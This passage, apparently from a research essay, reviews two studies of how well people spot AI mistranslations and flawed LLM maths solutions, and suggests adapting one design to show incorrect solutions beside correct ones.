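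*Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an interface that comes closer to testing this. People learn to recognise when an AI has mistranslated speech, then choose which sentences need a professional translator. They lose points if they miss an error that leads a question-answering program to a wrong answer. The scoring rewards finding the particular sentences that matter, so people can't do well just by distrusting every translation. Some users also see a transcript of the speech, and others see the suspected errors highlighted.

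Neither interface places good and bad replies side by side or asks people to describe the difference. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) used a design that could be adapted to do both. It planted errors in some solutions to school maths problems and randomly assigned undergraduates to review the solutions in one of four layouts, with 125 students in the final analysis. An adapted version could run the direct test of contrast proposed earlier for pictures by showing incorrect solutions alone in one layout and beside correct ones in another.
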